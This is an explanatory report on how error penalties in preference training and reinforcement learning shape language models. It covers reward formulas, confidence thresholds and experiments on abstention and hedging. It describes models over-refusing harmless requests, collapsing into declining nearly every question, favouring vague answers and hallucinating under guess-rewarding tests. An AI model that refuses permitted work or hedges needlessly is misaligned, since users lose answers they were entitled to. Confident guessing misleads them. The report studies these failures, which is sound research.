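# Do harsh penalties in preference training make language models bland and hedging?

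## What is preference training, and where do penalties enter it?

Preference training is the stage of building an AI assistant in which developers tune a language model on judgements, made by people or other models, about which answers are better. The underlying model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and preference training does much to turn it into an assistant that answers questions in a helpful tone.

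Users have complained for years that such assistants are bland. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on these methods, lists the common signs in early chat models, including stock phrases, hedging, over-apologising and refusals of harmless requests. One possible cause is asymmetric feedback, which penalises an error more than it rewards a good answer, with both measured against a safe alternative such as not answering. Judging that explanation requires knowing how the training works and where a penalty could enter it.

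### From base model to assistant

A base model has been pretrained on text but not yet tuned as an assistant, and it does little besides continue text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked OpenAI's base model GPT-3 what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. GPT-3's continuation was that the pumpkin would pull the cannonball in because pumpkins are strong magnets. The paper also introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned in three steps that became the standard recipe.

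Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. Contractors write good answers, such as "The pumpkin would almost certainly burst", and the model learns to imitate them. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts. SFT teaches the model the form of question and answer, but each example shows only one acceptable answer, not what makes another answer worse.

Comparisons supply that information. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and the developers split each ranking into pairs. Suppose answer A is "It would almost certainly explode" and answer B is "There is no way to accurately predict what will happen", which is how InstructGPT's real answer began. A rater who prefers A leaves a record that A beat B. Developers then train a reward model, a second model that gives every answer a score r, so that the scores fit the raters' choices under the Bradley–Terry formula:

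P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The formula predicts that raters will choose A about 73% of the time if A scores one point more than B, and half the time if the scores are equal.

In the third step the model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Left to itself this process exploits flaws in the reward model. Lambert gives the example of models that repeat rare tokens because the tokens happen to raise the score. Developers therefore hold the model near a reference model, usually a frozen copy from the end of SFT, and maximise

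E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the model in training and π_ref the reference model. The KL divergence measures how far the two models' probabilities have drifted apart, and β sets the price of drifting. The best solution to this problem has a simple form. For any two answers to the same prompt,

π(A) / π(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] · exp((r_A − r_B) / β)

Suppose these are the only two possible answers. The SFT model gives the direct one 30% of the time and the hedged one 70%, and the direct one scores a point higher. With β at 1, the direct answer's share rises to 54%. With β at 0.1 and the same judgements from raters, it rises above 99.9%.

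Direct preference optimization (DPO) optimizes the same objective without a separate reward model. It trains directly on the pairs, widening the gap between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, each measured against the reference model. Lambert notes that, as a side effect, DPO often lowers the probability of both answers, though it lowers the rejected answer's probability more, and that the lost probability may go to answers outside the training data.

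A program can check the momentum of a five-kilogram cannonball moving at 100 metres per second (500 kg·m/s), though it cannot mark the pumpkin answer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses tasks that can be checked this way, and an automatic check replaces the reward model. RLVR is not strictly preference training, since nobody judges which answer is better, but developers now routinely combine the two. A penalty is easiest to vary in RLVR because the designer sets the points directly. Training recipes have also grown longer. Lambert describes 2026 models whose developers train several specialists and then merge their skills into one final model, with nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for Nemotron 3 Ultra. These longer recipes make it harder to trace a bland sentence in a finished product back to one stage.

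### Where asymmetry can enter

Penalties enter most visibly through the scoring rule. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical scheme in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one. A designer can also assign 0 for not answering. The error penalty, λ, is the number of points lost for a wrong answer when a right one earns 1 and no answer earns 0.

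A designer can also keep the points the same and change the loss weights, which set how strongly each kind of example affects the model during training. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which trains a model on single thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, has separate weights for good and bad examples, though *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a default of 1 for both.

Even with equal points and equal weights, the proportion of bad examples can tilt the training. In one experiment in *KTO* (2024), the researchers discarded up to 90% of the good examples before tuning Llama-7B, leaving up to ten bad examples for every good one. The tuned model still outperformed one tuned with DPO, but the experiment tested overall performance, so it doesn't show how the imbalance affected hedging or variety. In RLVR, the proportion depends on the model's ability. A model that fails three problems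 in four receives three penalties for every reward.

Instructions to raters can introduce an asymmetry that appears nowhere in the code. InstructGPT sometimes told users that a simple question had no single answer when it plainly had one. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was because they had asked raters to reward epistemic humility, which may have led raters to favour hedged answers and the reward model to score them higher. They did not test this by changing the instructions. They also told raters to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the same cautious answer could lose in training and win in evaluation.

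Finally, developers can score safety separately from quality and give it its own penalty. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) studies such a set-up, with a cost function alongside the reward function. In constrained training generally, the model maximises reward while keeping its expected cost under a limit, and a multiplier sets how heavily exceeding that limit is penalised. A large multiplier can make a refusal score higher overall than a full answer, even where the full answer has the better quality score.

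### Why "harsh" needs a comparison

Ordinary preference data doesn't show how harshly a rater judged an answer. Many rating interfaces ask how much better one answer is, on a scale of five or eight steps, but according to Lambert the common practice is to keep only which answer won. A rater who finds answer B slightly stiff and a rater who finds it dangerous therefore usually leave the same record. Llama 2's training loss did include the strength of the preference as a margin, but the Llama 3 team removed the margin after seeing diminishing gains.

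The Bradley–Terry score reflects how consistently raters prefer one answer to another. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, the fitted gap between the two scores is about 0.4 points; if 95% do, it is about 2.9. A mild fault that everyone notices can therefore lower an answer's score more than a serious one that half the raters miss. Even the preferred answer may be wrong, since raters can only choose among the answers they are shown.

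The predicted preference between two answers depends only on the difference in their scores, r_A − r_B, so adding ten points to every answer does not change it. Ouyang and colleagues used this when they shifted their reward model so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) shows more generally that two reward functions produce the same preferences and the same optimal model if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. A scheme that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for silence and −3 for an error is therefore equivalent for this purpose to one that gives 5, 4 and 1, although the second has no negative scores.

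Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm popular for reasoning tasks, makes the point concrete. It samples several answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. An answer with a positive result becomes more likely and one with a negative result less likely. Take eight answers to the momentum problem, two right and six wrong. The right ones get about +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58, whether an error costs one point or ten, because the division cancels the difference. Now let two of the six wrong answers become "I don't know", worth 0:

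| Error penalty λ | Right answer | "I don't know" | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 1 | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| 10 | +1.09 | +0.90 | −1.00 |

Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 barely changes the push against wrong answers, but it triples the push towards "I don't know", which is now rewarded almost as much as a right answer. How sure a model must be before answering is better than saying "I don't know" depends on the gaps between the rewards for a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know".

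The equivalence between shifted scores describes the optimum, but real training runs stop short of it and learn from limited samples. It can therefore matter whether an update makes right answers more likely or wrong answers less likely. Zhu and colleagues tested the two separately by training some models only on their right answers (reward-only training) and others only on their wrong ones (penalty-only training).

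### Five complaints under one word

People who call a model bland may mean any of five things, and each has its own measure.

| Outcome | For the pumpkin question | How researchers can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging: words that weaken commitment | "It might break, but it is hard to be sure." | Frequency of weakening words, or ratings of how sure an answer sounds, set against accuracy |
| Abstention: declining because of uncertainty | "I don't know." | Share of questions left unanswered, read beside the error rate on the rest |
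| Over-refusal: refusing a harmless request that resembles a harmful one | "I can't help with firing weapons." | Share of refusals on harmless prompts chosen for that resemblance |
| Low output diversity: answers to one prompt that barely differ | Fifty samples, nearly the same sentence | Entropy, pass@k, or the similarity of the samples |
| Dull prose | A correct answer in stock phrases and numbered points | Readers' blind preferences, with counts of length, lists and jargon as rough proxies |

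Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it concentrates it on a few. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Variety raises pass@k when k is large, but pass@k also rises with ability, so on its own it is an imperfect measure of diversity. Neither entropy nor pass@k measures whether a reader would enjoy the text.

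Vagueness is easy to confuse with hedging. A vague answer makes broad claims that are hard to prove wrong, but it may sound entirely confident. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to make them vaguer and compared reward models' choices with people's. The reward models disagreed with people more than half the time, and favored the vague versions more than people did. The researchers suggest that vague statements may attract fewer penalties in training data because they are harder to falsify, which is a small version of the argument about harsh feedback.

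The five outcomes can move in opposite directions, sometimes within one model, so a single score for "blandness" would hide the differences between them. InstructGPT hedged too much about the pumpkin, but Ouyang and colleagues also report that it followed most instructions even where doing so could cause harm, so it refused too little. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and wrote a paragraph of "some experts believe", so it hedged heavily but did not abstain. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything abstains completely and has almost no variety, but it makes no hedged claims.

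### The hypothesis and its rivals

This report tests the hypothesis that when training penalizes errors much more than it rewards good answers, relative to a safe alternative, the model moves towards that alternative, producing some mixture of hedging, abstention, refusal, sameness and dull text. Several rival explanations don't require harsh penalties. Rewards may reduce variety by concentrating probability on answers that have already succeeded. Variety may also disappear during SFT, before any answer is penalized. Raters and reward models may favour cautious, long or list-shaped answers, a preference that reinforcement learning then amplifies. Refusals may come from deliberate choices about safety data, or from the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation. Lambert points to both when discussing the 2023 chat models that refused to explain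 how to "kill" a running computer program.

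## When does a penalty make it pay to hedge or say nothing?

### The confidence threshold

Under an error penalty of λ, an answer that has probability p of being right earns on average

p · 1 − (1 − p) · λ

Silence earns 0, so answering pays only when this sum is above zero, which means

p > λ / (1 + λ)

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives the threshold in this form. *Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026) traces the idea back to Chow's 1957 and 1970 papers on the "reject option", which lets a classifier decline to label a doubtful case.

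| Error penalty λ | Confidence needed before answering pays | Average points from answering at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0% | +0.8 |
| 1 | above 50% | +0.6 |
| 3 | above 75% | +0.2 |
| 10 | above 91% | −1.2 |
| 20 | above 95% | −3.2 |

The confidence threshold for answering rises fastest at low penalties. Raising the penalty from 0 to 3 lifts the threshold by 75 percentage points, while raising it from 10 to 20 lifts the threshold by about four. The effect on a given model depends on how confident it is. A model that is 97% sure of nearly everything should keep answering even at a penalty of 20. For a model that is never more than 90% sure, a penalty of 10 makes "I don't know" the best reply to every question.

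The penalty needed to make silence the better choice also depends on how many answers are possible. On a yes-or-no question, the likelier answer is right at least half the time, so silence can be better only if the penalty exceeds 1 point. With four options, the penalty must exceed a third of a point. A blind guess at a stranger's birthday has about one chance in 365 of being right, so a penalty of three thousandths of a point is enough to make silence better than guessing.

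### Adding hedged answers

Real assistants can also answer with a "probably". Suppose a hedged answer earns 0.6 if right and loses 0.5 if wrong, while a confident answer earns 1 if right and loses 1 if wrong. Hedging beats silence when

0.6p − 0.5(1 − p) > 0, or p > 45%

and a confident answer beats a hedged one when

p − (1 − p) > 0.6p − 0.5(1 − p), or p > 56%

Hedging is therefore best only between about 45% and 56% confidence. If a confident error loses 3 points and nothing else changes, the lower limit stays at 45% but the upper limit rises to 86%. At 80% confidence, a plain statement then earns 0.2 points on average and a hedged one earns 0.38, so a model that is right four times in five would do best to add "I think" every time.

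In this example, the harsher penalty for confident errors turns some confident answers into hedged ones but doesn't make silence more common. If the penalty for hedged errors also triples, to 1.5 points, silence is best up to 71% confidence and hedging is best only between 71% and 79%. Penalizing every error harshly therefore mostly encourages silence.

Hedging can be the best choice at some level of confidence only if it cuts the loss from an error by a larger fraction than it cuts the gain from being right. Here it cuts the gain by 40%. It cuts the loss by 50%, only slightly more, when the penalty for a confident error is 1, but by about 83% when the penalty is 3. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models favour vague answers, which can offer similar protection without expressing doubt.

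The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks these outcomes from best to worst: confident right answer, hedged right answer, no answer, hedged wrong answer, confident wrong answer. The points in the example above follow the same order. But OpenAI attaches no numbers to the ranking, and the order alone isn't enough to work out when a model should hedge. If a hedged right answer earned 0.4 instead of 0.6, the order would be the same, but with a one-point penalty for confident errors, hedging would never be the best choice. The order also doesn't show that an error loses more points than a right answer earns, since any λ above zero would fit.

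In the Model Spec, OpenAI also asks for more explicit uncertainty where a wrong answer could do serious harm, which amounts to a penalty that rises with the stakes. It discourages needless caution too. For a difficult mathematics problem, "This question is too hard for me" and a confident wrong solution both count as violations, while admitting failure after several attempts is only a minor issue. Putting "If I remember correctly" before a correct and widely known value is also a minor issue. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record further revisions in December 2025 and August 2026. The August revision added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. OpenAI says that it trains its models to follow the Model Spec, but the ranking states what the company intends and does not reveal the weights it uses in training.

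### A risky joke and a safe toast

Creative requests have no right answer, but a reply can still please or offend. For example, when asked for a wedding toast, the reference model might write a bold one, built on a risky joke, 30% of the time and a safe one 70% of the time. The bold toast is equally likely to earn 2 points or lose 1, for an average of 0.5. The safe toast always earns 0.3.

The formula for the best trained model, from the previous section, can also be written as

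π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

Training multiplies each kind of reply's share under the reference model by a factor that grows with its reward. If β is 1 and r is the average reward for each kind, the bold toast gets a weight of 0.3 · e^0.5 ≈ 0.49 and the safe one gets 0.7 · e^0.3 ≈ 0.94. The bold share is therefore 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.94), or about 34%, up from 30% before training.

If the penalty for a failed joke rises from 1 point to 4, the bold toast's average falls to −1, its weight to 0.11 and its share to about 10%. Successful jokes still earn 2 points, but they become rarer along with the failures. If a successful joke earned 5 points instead, the average would return to 0.5 and the bold share to 34%, so the size of the penalty matters only in relation to the reward.

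When β is 0.1 instead of 1, the same rise in the penalty cuts the bold share from 76% to about one in a million. Any penalty above 1.4 points makes the bold toast score lower on average than the safe one, and when β is low, even a small disadvantage nearly eliminates bold toasts.

### Telling good replies from bad ones

The fall from 34% to 10% depends on the assumption that the model can't tell a joke that will succeed from one that will fail. If it can tell them apart, training can separately raise the probability of the good jokes and lower that of the bad ones. The table gives the results for the same toast, including an intermediate case in which the model sorts its jokes correctly four times in five.

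| How well the model can tell | Good bold toasts, penalty 1 → 4 | Bad bold toasts, penalty 1 → 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 17% → 5% | 17% → 5% |
| Correctly four times in five | 31% → 21% | 12% → 6% |
| Perfectly | 53% → 54% | 3% → 0.1% |

With perfect discrimination, the harsher penalty removes only bad jokes, and good ones become very slightly more common. With no discrimination, it removes good and bad jokes alike. The middle row is probably the most realistic, and there the penalty removes half of the bad jokes but also a third of the good ones.

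Factual questions work the same way. Suppose a model would get 60 out of 100 questions right if it answered them all, and an error penalty of 3 sets the threshold for answering at 75%. If it estimates a 60% chance of being right on every question, it should answer none, which gives up all 60 right answers. If it can separate 50 questions on which it is 90% likely to be right from 50 on which it is 30% likely, it should answer only the first 50. On average it then gets 45 right and 5 wrong, scores 30 points and gives up only 15 right answers.

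*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses an equivalent scoring rule, notes that the rule gives a model an incentive to abstain when unsure but does not ensure that the model knows its true chance of success. How much abstention can help also depends on the problem. Jiang analysed programs that learn yes-or-no labels from examples. When the task is to find a single cut-off, the doubtful cases all lie in one gap between known examples, and abstaining there removes much of the loss added by a harsher penalty. When the task is to find an interval, a short one could lie between almost any two examples, so with enough examples abstention cuts the loss by at most a constant factor, however harsh the penalty.

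### The opposite worry: too little penalty

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes the influential argument that language models face too little penalty for errors. The paper tries to explain hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. A version appeared in *Nature* in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

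Part of their explanation concerns pretraining. They prove that a base model's error rate must be at least roughly twice its rate of mistakes in sorting valid statements from invalid ones. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could use to sort them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A later penalty would also help least with these facts, unless the model can at least recognise that it has never learned them.

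The rest of the explanation concerns scoring. Most tests of language models count only right answers, so an error and an "I don't know" both earn 0. With no penalty for errors (λ = 0), any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, could give partial credit, but it might still score "I don't know" below a passable answer that contained a hallucination.

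*Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) gives results for two older OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. These results show what accuracy scores leave out. The last three rows show the same results scored with different penalties.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | A model that never answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% | 0% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% | 0% |
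| No answer | 52% | 1% | 100% |
| Points per 100 questions, λ = 0 | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| Points per 100 questions, λ = 1 | −4 | −51 | 0 |
| Points per 100 questions, λ = 3 | −56 | −201 | 0 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher, although it made almost three times as many errors as the other model. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per error reverses the order. Above 0.85 points, a model that never answers outscores both. On a hard test, a penalty a little larger than one that removes the incentive to guess can therefore make never answering the best strategy.

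OpenAI acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The argument also depends on developers choosing and tuning models to do well on the leading scoreboards. But training can contain the same incentive. If the automatic check in RLVR marks "I don't know" as incorrect, the usual scheme of +1 and −1 is equivalent to λ = 0 despite its negative scores, because "I don't know" gets the same −1 as a wrong answer.

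Training can penalize a model too little in one area and too much in another. For example, a developer could reward the model for guessing on factual tests and punish it for any reply that might offend.

### What happens when a test states the penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose that test prompts tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and state the penalty for a mistake as t / (1 − t) points. This is the earlier formula solved for λ. A threshold of 90% gives a penalty of 9, and one of 75% gives a penalty of 3 (the preprint prints 2, which does not fit its formula). Some exams for people have worked this way, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the same work, Vempala said the score for a wrong answer could be "as negative as you want", depending on the target confidence.

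When the penalty for wrong answers is hidden, no single model can do best at every penalty level, because a higher penalty favors more caution. When the penalty is stated, one model can do best at every level by answering whenever its confidence is high enough for that penalty and saying "I don't know" otherwise. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioral calibration. They concede that sorting responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out hedged answers and differences in how serious errors are.

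The 2026 version of the proposal, called "open rubric", gives 1 for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error, which leaves the best choices unchanged. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that Kalai and colleagues tried the rule on four frontier models, and that all four abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, each scored less than it would have by never answering.

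Models responded even less to penalties in other tests. Wang and colleagues told a range of models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, about penalties of up to 100 points, and the models still answered almost everything. Explicitly telling them to use their own confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference. The researchers then applied the threshold themselves, accepting an answer only when the model's stated confidence was high enough. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, this raised the scores of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more, but every score stayed below zero, so answering nothing would have scored higher. GPT-4.1-mini, for instance, reported an average confidence of 91% when its answers were nearly always wrong.

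Moon separated the effect of the penalty from that of the wording, using 12 versions of four small open models. At a threshold of 75%, adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. Abstention had little room to rise by then, but without the line it also fell, by 5.5 points. When the prompt allowed abstention but gave no threshold, the models abstained 55% of the time. A high abstention rate in such a test may therefore be due to the wording of the prompt rather than the penalty.

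Moon also asked each model whether its own answer was correct, converted the response into a probability using questions with known answers, and applied the threshold to that probability rather than leaving the decision to the model. The models then answered 46% of questions at a 50% threshold, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%, much as the arithmetic requires. But when the method was calibrated on one set of trivia questions and used on another, it scored worse at the 75% threshold than answering nothing would have. The models could partly tell good answers from bad ones, but not well enough for the method to work reliably across different kinds of questions.

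These experiments test whether a finished model follows a rule in its prompt, not how a penalty affects a model during training. A model can ignore a sentence about losing 100 points, but a training update changes the probabilities of its answers whether or not it can apply the threshold. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) introduces Reinforced Hesitation, a method that puts the penalty into the training reward.

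## What happened when researchers raised the penalty for wrong answers?

The most direct test of the hypothesis is to train the same model several times and change only the penalty. Mohamadi, Wang and Li do this in *Honesty over Accuracy*, released in November 2025 and since expanded. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, uses the scoring rule from the previous section as the training reward, which deducts λ points for each wrong answer.

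### Logic puzzles

The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on 80,000 "knights and knaves" puzzles. Each puzzle lists statements by five to seven islanders who either always tell the truth or always lie, and the task is to work out which islanders are lying. About a third of the puzzles were hard, with nested conditions. The prompt allowed "I don't know" as an answer.

| Error penalty λ | Wrong answers | "I don't know" |
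|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 15% | almost never |
| 1, 2 and 5 | under 2% | 5–10% of easy puzzles, 60–95% of hard ones |
| 10 | under 1% | about 10% of easy puzzles, over 95% of hard ones |
| 20 | none | every puzzle |

Even a penalty of 1 removed most of the errors, and most abstentions were on hard puzzles. The share of attempted answers that were correct rose from 84% with no penalty to 95% at λ = 1 and over 99% at λ = 10.

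At λ = 20 the model stopped answering entirely, and the confidence threshold alone doesn't explain why. The threshold at that penalty is 95%, and the model trained at λ = 10 was right on more than 99% of the puzzles it answered. Scored with a penalty of 20, the λ = 10 model still averaged 0.56 points per puzzle, while a model that never answers gets 0. Training at λ = 20 therefore missed a better strategy that the same base model had learned under a milder penalty.

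The λ = 10 run came close to the same result. Around step 80 the model declined 97% of easy puzzles, but by step 300 it declined only 10%. Anyone who had stopped the run at step 80 would have concluded that a penalty of 10 makes the model decline almost every puzzle. The runs lasted only 312 steps, so the λ = 20 model might also have recovered with more training.

A second penalty may have caused some of the early "I don't know" replies. A reply that exceeded the length limit or broke the required format lost 1.5λ, more than a wrong answer did. At the start of training, the model exceeded the limit on about 90% of hard puzzles and 25% of easy ones. At λ = 10, each of these replies lost 15 points, and the model could avoid that loss by quickly answering "I don't know".

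The penalized models could still solve many of the puzzles they declined. The unpenalized model solved one puzzle on every attempt, while the λ = 10 model declined it 72% of the time and solved it on the remaining attempts. The researchers also gave each puzzle to the λ = 1 model up to 64 times and took the first answer that wasn't "I don't know". This raised the share of right answers from 77.5% to 92.5% but also led to some extra errors.

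### Mathematics and medicine

The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3.5-4B on difficult competition mathematics and with Qwen3-1.7B on four-option medical exam questions. The table gives percentages of all answers.

| λ | Maths: right | Maths: no answer | Maths: wrong | Medicine: right | Medicine: no answer | Medicine: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5 | 0.1 | 11.4 | 50.1 | 0.0 | 49.9 |
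| 1 | 87.6 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 31.9 | 46.2 | 21.9 |
| 2 | 85.8 | 8.2 | 6.1 | 15.9 | 78.9 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 81.8 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 6.3 | 92.8 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 62.9 | 34.4 | 2.8 | – | 99.6 | – |

In mathematics, raising the penalty (λ) from 0 to 1 nearly halved the errors and reduced right answers by less than one percentage point. Raising it from 5 to 10 reduced right answers far more, by 19 points, and errors by only 2.5 points, so nearly eight right answers were lost for each error avoided. This still improved the score under the λ = 10 rule, because an error then subtracts as much as ten right answers add.

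Whether the higher penalty was better for users depends on how much errors harm them. The λ = 10 model mostly declined 878 of the 2,538 test problems. The unpenalized model got 75% of its attempts at those problems right, which is well below the 91% that the penalty requires, but a student checking homework might still prefer to have the answers.

The medical model stopped answering at a penalty of 10, lower than the penalty at which the puzzle model stopped, and here the threshold does explain why. At λ = 5, the medical model gave few answers and only 87% of them were right, so few if any questions would have cleared the 91% threshold that a penalty of 10 sets. The mathematics model still answered two-thirds of its problems at that penalty, so how harsh a penalty is depends on what the model can do.

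The researchers also scored every model under every penalty. On the mathematics problems, the model trained without a penalty averaged 0.89 points when wrong answers lost no points and −0.20 when each lost 10. The model trained at λ = 10 averaged 0.64 and 0.39 under the same two conditions. Each model generally outscored the others at or near the penalty it was trained with, and no model scored highest under every penalty. On mathematics, the model trained with the penalty being applied scored highest at three of the five penalties, and a model trained with a neighbouring penalty scored slightly higher at the other two.

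The researchers also tried to train one model to cover all these cases by drawing a penalty at random for each training problem and stating it in the prompt. The resulting model abstained more at higher penalties, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 for the separately trained models. It behaved much like a model trained at the average penalty of 3.6.

### Penalties that appear only in the prompt

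Telling an already trained model about a penalty has even less effect. *Honesty over Accuracy* tested 11 leading models of 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, with stated penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100 points. The models almost never abstained on school mathematics. No model abstained on any of the 1,273 medical questions, although their error rates ranged from 6% to 36%.

Graduate-level science questions were a partial exception. GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of them with no stated penalty and on 20.8% at a penalty of 100. DeepSeek-Chat's abstention rate rose from 1.6% to 10.9%. In one school mathematics transcript, DeepSeek-V3 noted that the question was ambiguous, mentioned the penalty, wrote that "I don't know" was the safest reply, and then gave a wrong answer.

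In the tests by Wang and colleagues described earlier, newer models also kept answering when the stated penalty rose, and neither their accuracy nor their reported confidence changed. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tested whether models could find the right legal authority. Most generative models rarely abstained and often chose the wrong ruling. A different kind of system, trained to return probabilities that match outcomes, made the fewest wrong choices, but it abstained on about a quarter of the items that had a correct answer.

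Prompt wording can't explain the results of Reinforced Hesitation either. Before penalty training, the researchers raised the error penalty stated in their medical model's prompt from 1 point to 5, and the model's abstention rate fell from 6.6% to 5.9%. The much larger differences in the table above came from training.

### How a one-point penalty can silence a model

Several other groups have trained models with three-valued rewards, usually +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error (λ = 1). *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used this reward on factual questions with web pages supplied. Before training, its Llama 3.1 model (8 billion parameters) got 49% right and 44% wrong. After training, it got 57% right and 19% wrong, and abstained on the rest. Training without credit for abstaining produced slightly more right answers (60%) but about twice as many errors (40%).

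The researchers also tried three rewards for abstaining. With +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, an abstention reward of r is equivalent to an error penalty of (1 + r) / (1 − r), so varying r also tested the penalty on a small scale.

| Reward for abstaining | Equivalent λ | Right | No answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 1 | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
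| +0.5 | 3 | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

As the penalty rose, the model abstained steadily more often but never stopped answering altogether. But when Wei and colleagues kept the nominal penalty the same and replaced the language model that graded the answers with a simple rule-based grader, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and got almost none right. This is probably because a rigid grader marks some good answers wrong, which lowers the chance that an answer will earn a point. Unreliable grading can thus have the same effect as a harsh penalty.

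Other groups have found excessive abstention at λ = 1 even without such a grader. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reward often leads models to abstain on every question, which it calls the "abstention trap". The effect was less extreme in the paper's main comparison, but the model still got fewer questions right than before training. On Google search questions, with no web pages supplied, Qwen2.5-7B got 23% right before training. After training with the three-valued reward, it got 12% right and abstained on 83%, while a model trained with no credit for abstention got 37% right.

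Gao and colleagues trace the trap to the way GRPO compares answers within a group. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels the size of the penalty, as it did in the earlier example with only right and wrong answers, so a tiny penalty pushes the model towards abstaining as strongly as a huge one. Once every sample in a group is an abstention, the rewards are identical and the model stops learning from that question.

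Their remedy is to reward abstention only when none of the sampled answers is right, and to start with a stage in which errors on part of the training data carry no penalty. With Llama 3.1, this gave 43% right answers and 17% wrong ones, compared with 35% and 12% for the fixed reward. *TIAR* (2026) proposes a similar change. The fixed reward sets the threshold at 50% for every question, so *TIAR* varies the reward for abstaining from +1, when every attempt fails, to −1, when every attempt succeeds.

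The KL term, which is supposed to hold a model near its starting point, might seem to prevent such a collapse. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, show why it may not. Let p be the model's chance of answering a question, v the log-odds of answering, log(p / (1 − p)), and v₀ the log-odds before training. In the simplest case, training changes v in proportion to

p(1 − p) · [m − β(v − v₀)]

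where m is the average number of points from answering. The second term in the brackets is the pull back towards the starting point. Both terms are multiplied by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand. As the model falls silent, the reward for answering and the pull back towards answering fade together.

If each question had its own v, training would still settle close to the right threshold. But questions share parameters in a neural network, so points lost on hard questions can also make the model less likely to answer easy ones. Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mix of trivia questions on which a model that always answered would lose points overall. On 500 questions that the model could answer, its median chance of answering fell from 100% to under 1% within ten training steps, although it was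 still right at least 94% of the time when forced to answer. When the researchers removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, the median stayed at 100%.

This kind of collapse is easy to miss because refusing carries no penalty, so the average reward rises towards zero as the model stops answering. It can also be temporary. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, stopped answering by step 10 and gave no answers for about 6,000 steps, but its median chance of answering then returned to 100%. That was a single run. In these experiments the model chose between answering and refusing with its first token, and the researchers did not test refusals in free text.

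According to Che and colleagues, this kind of collapse happens only if always answering loses points on average, which helps to reconcile the other results. Wei and colleagues' Llama model started with more right answers than wrong ones, so always answering gained points at λ = 1. Gao and colleagues' Qwen model started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones, so always answering would lose points at that penalty. In Reinforced Hesitation, the penalty at which always answering breaks even is the unpenalized model's right answers divided by its wrong ones, or about 5 for the puzzles, 8 for mathematics and 1 for medicine. In the puzzle runs, near-total silence first appeared at λ = 10, above the break-even point, and did not occur at 5 or below.

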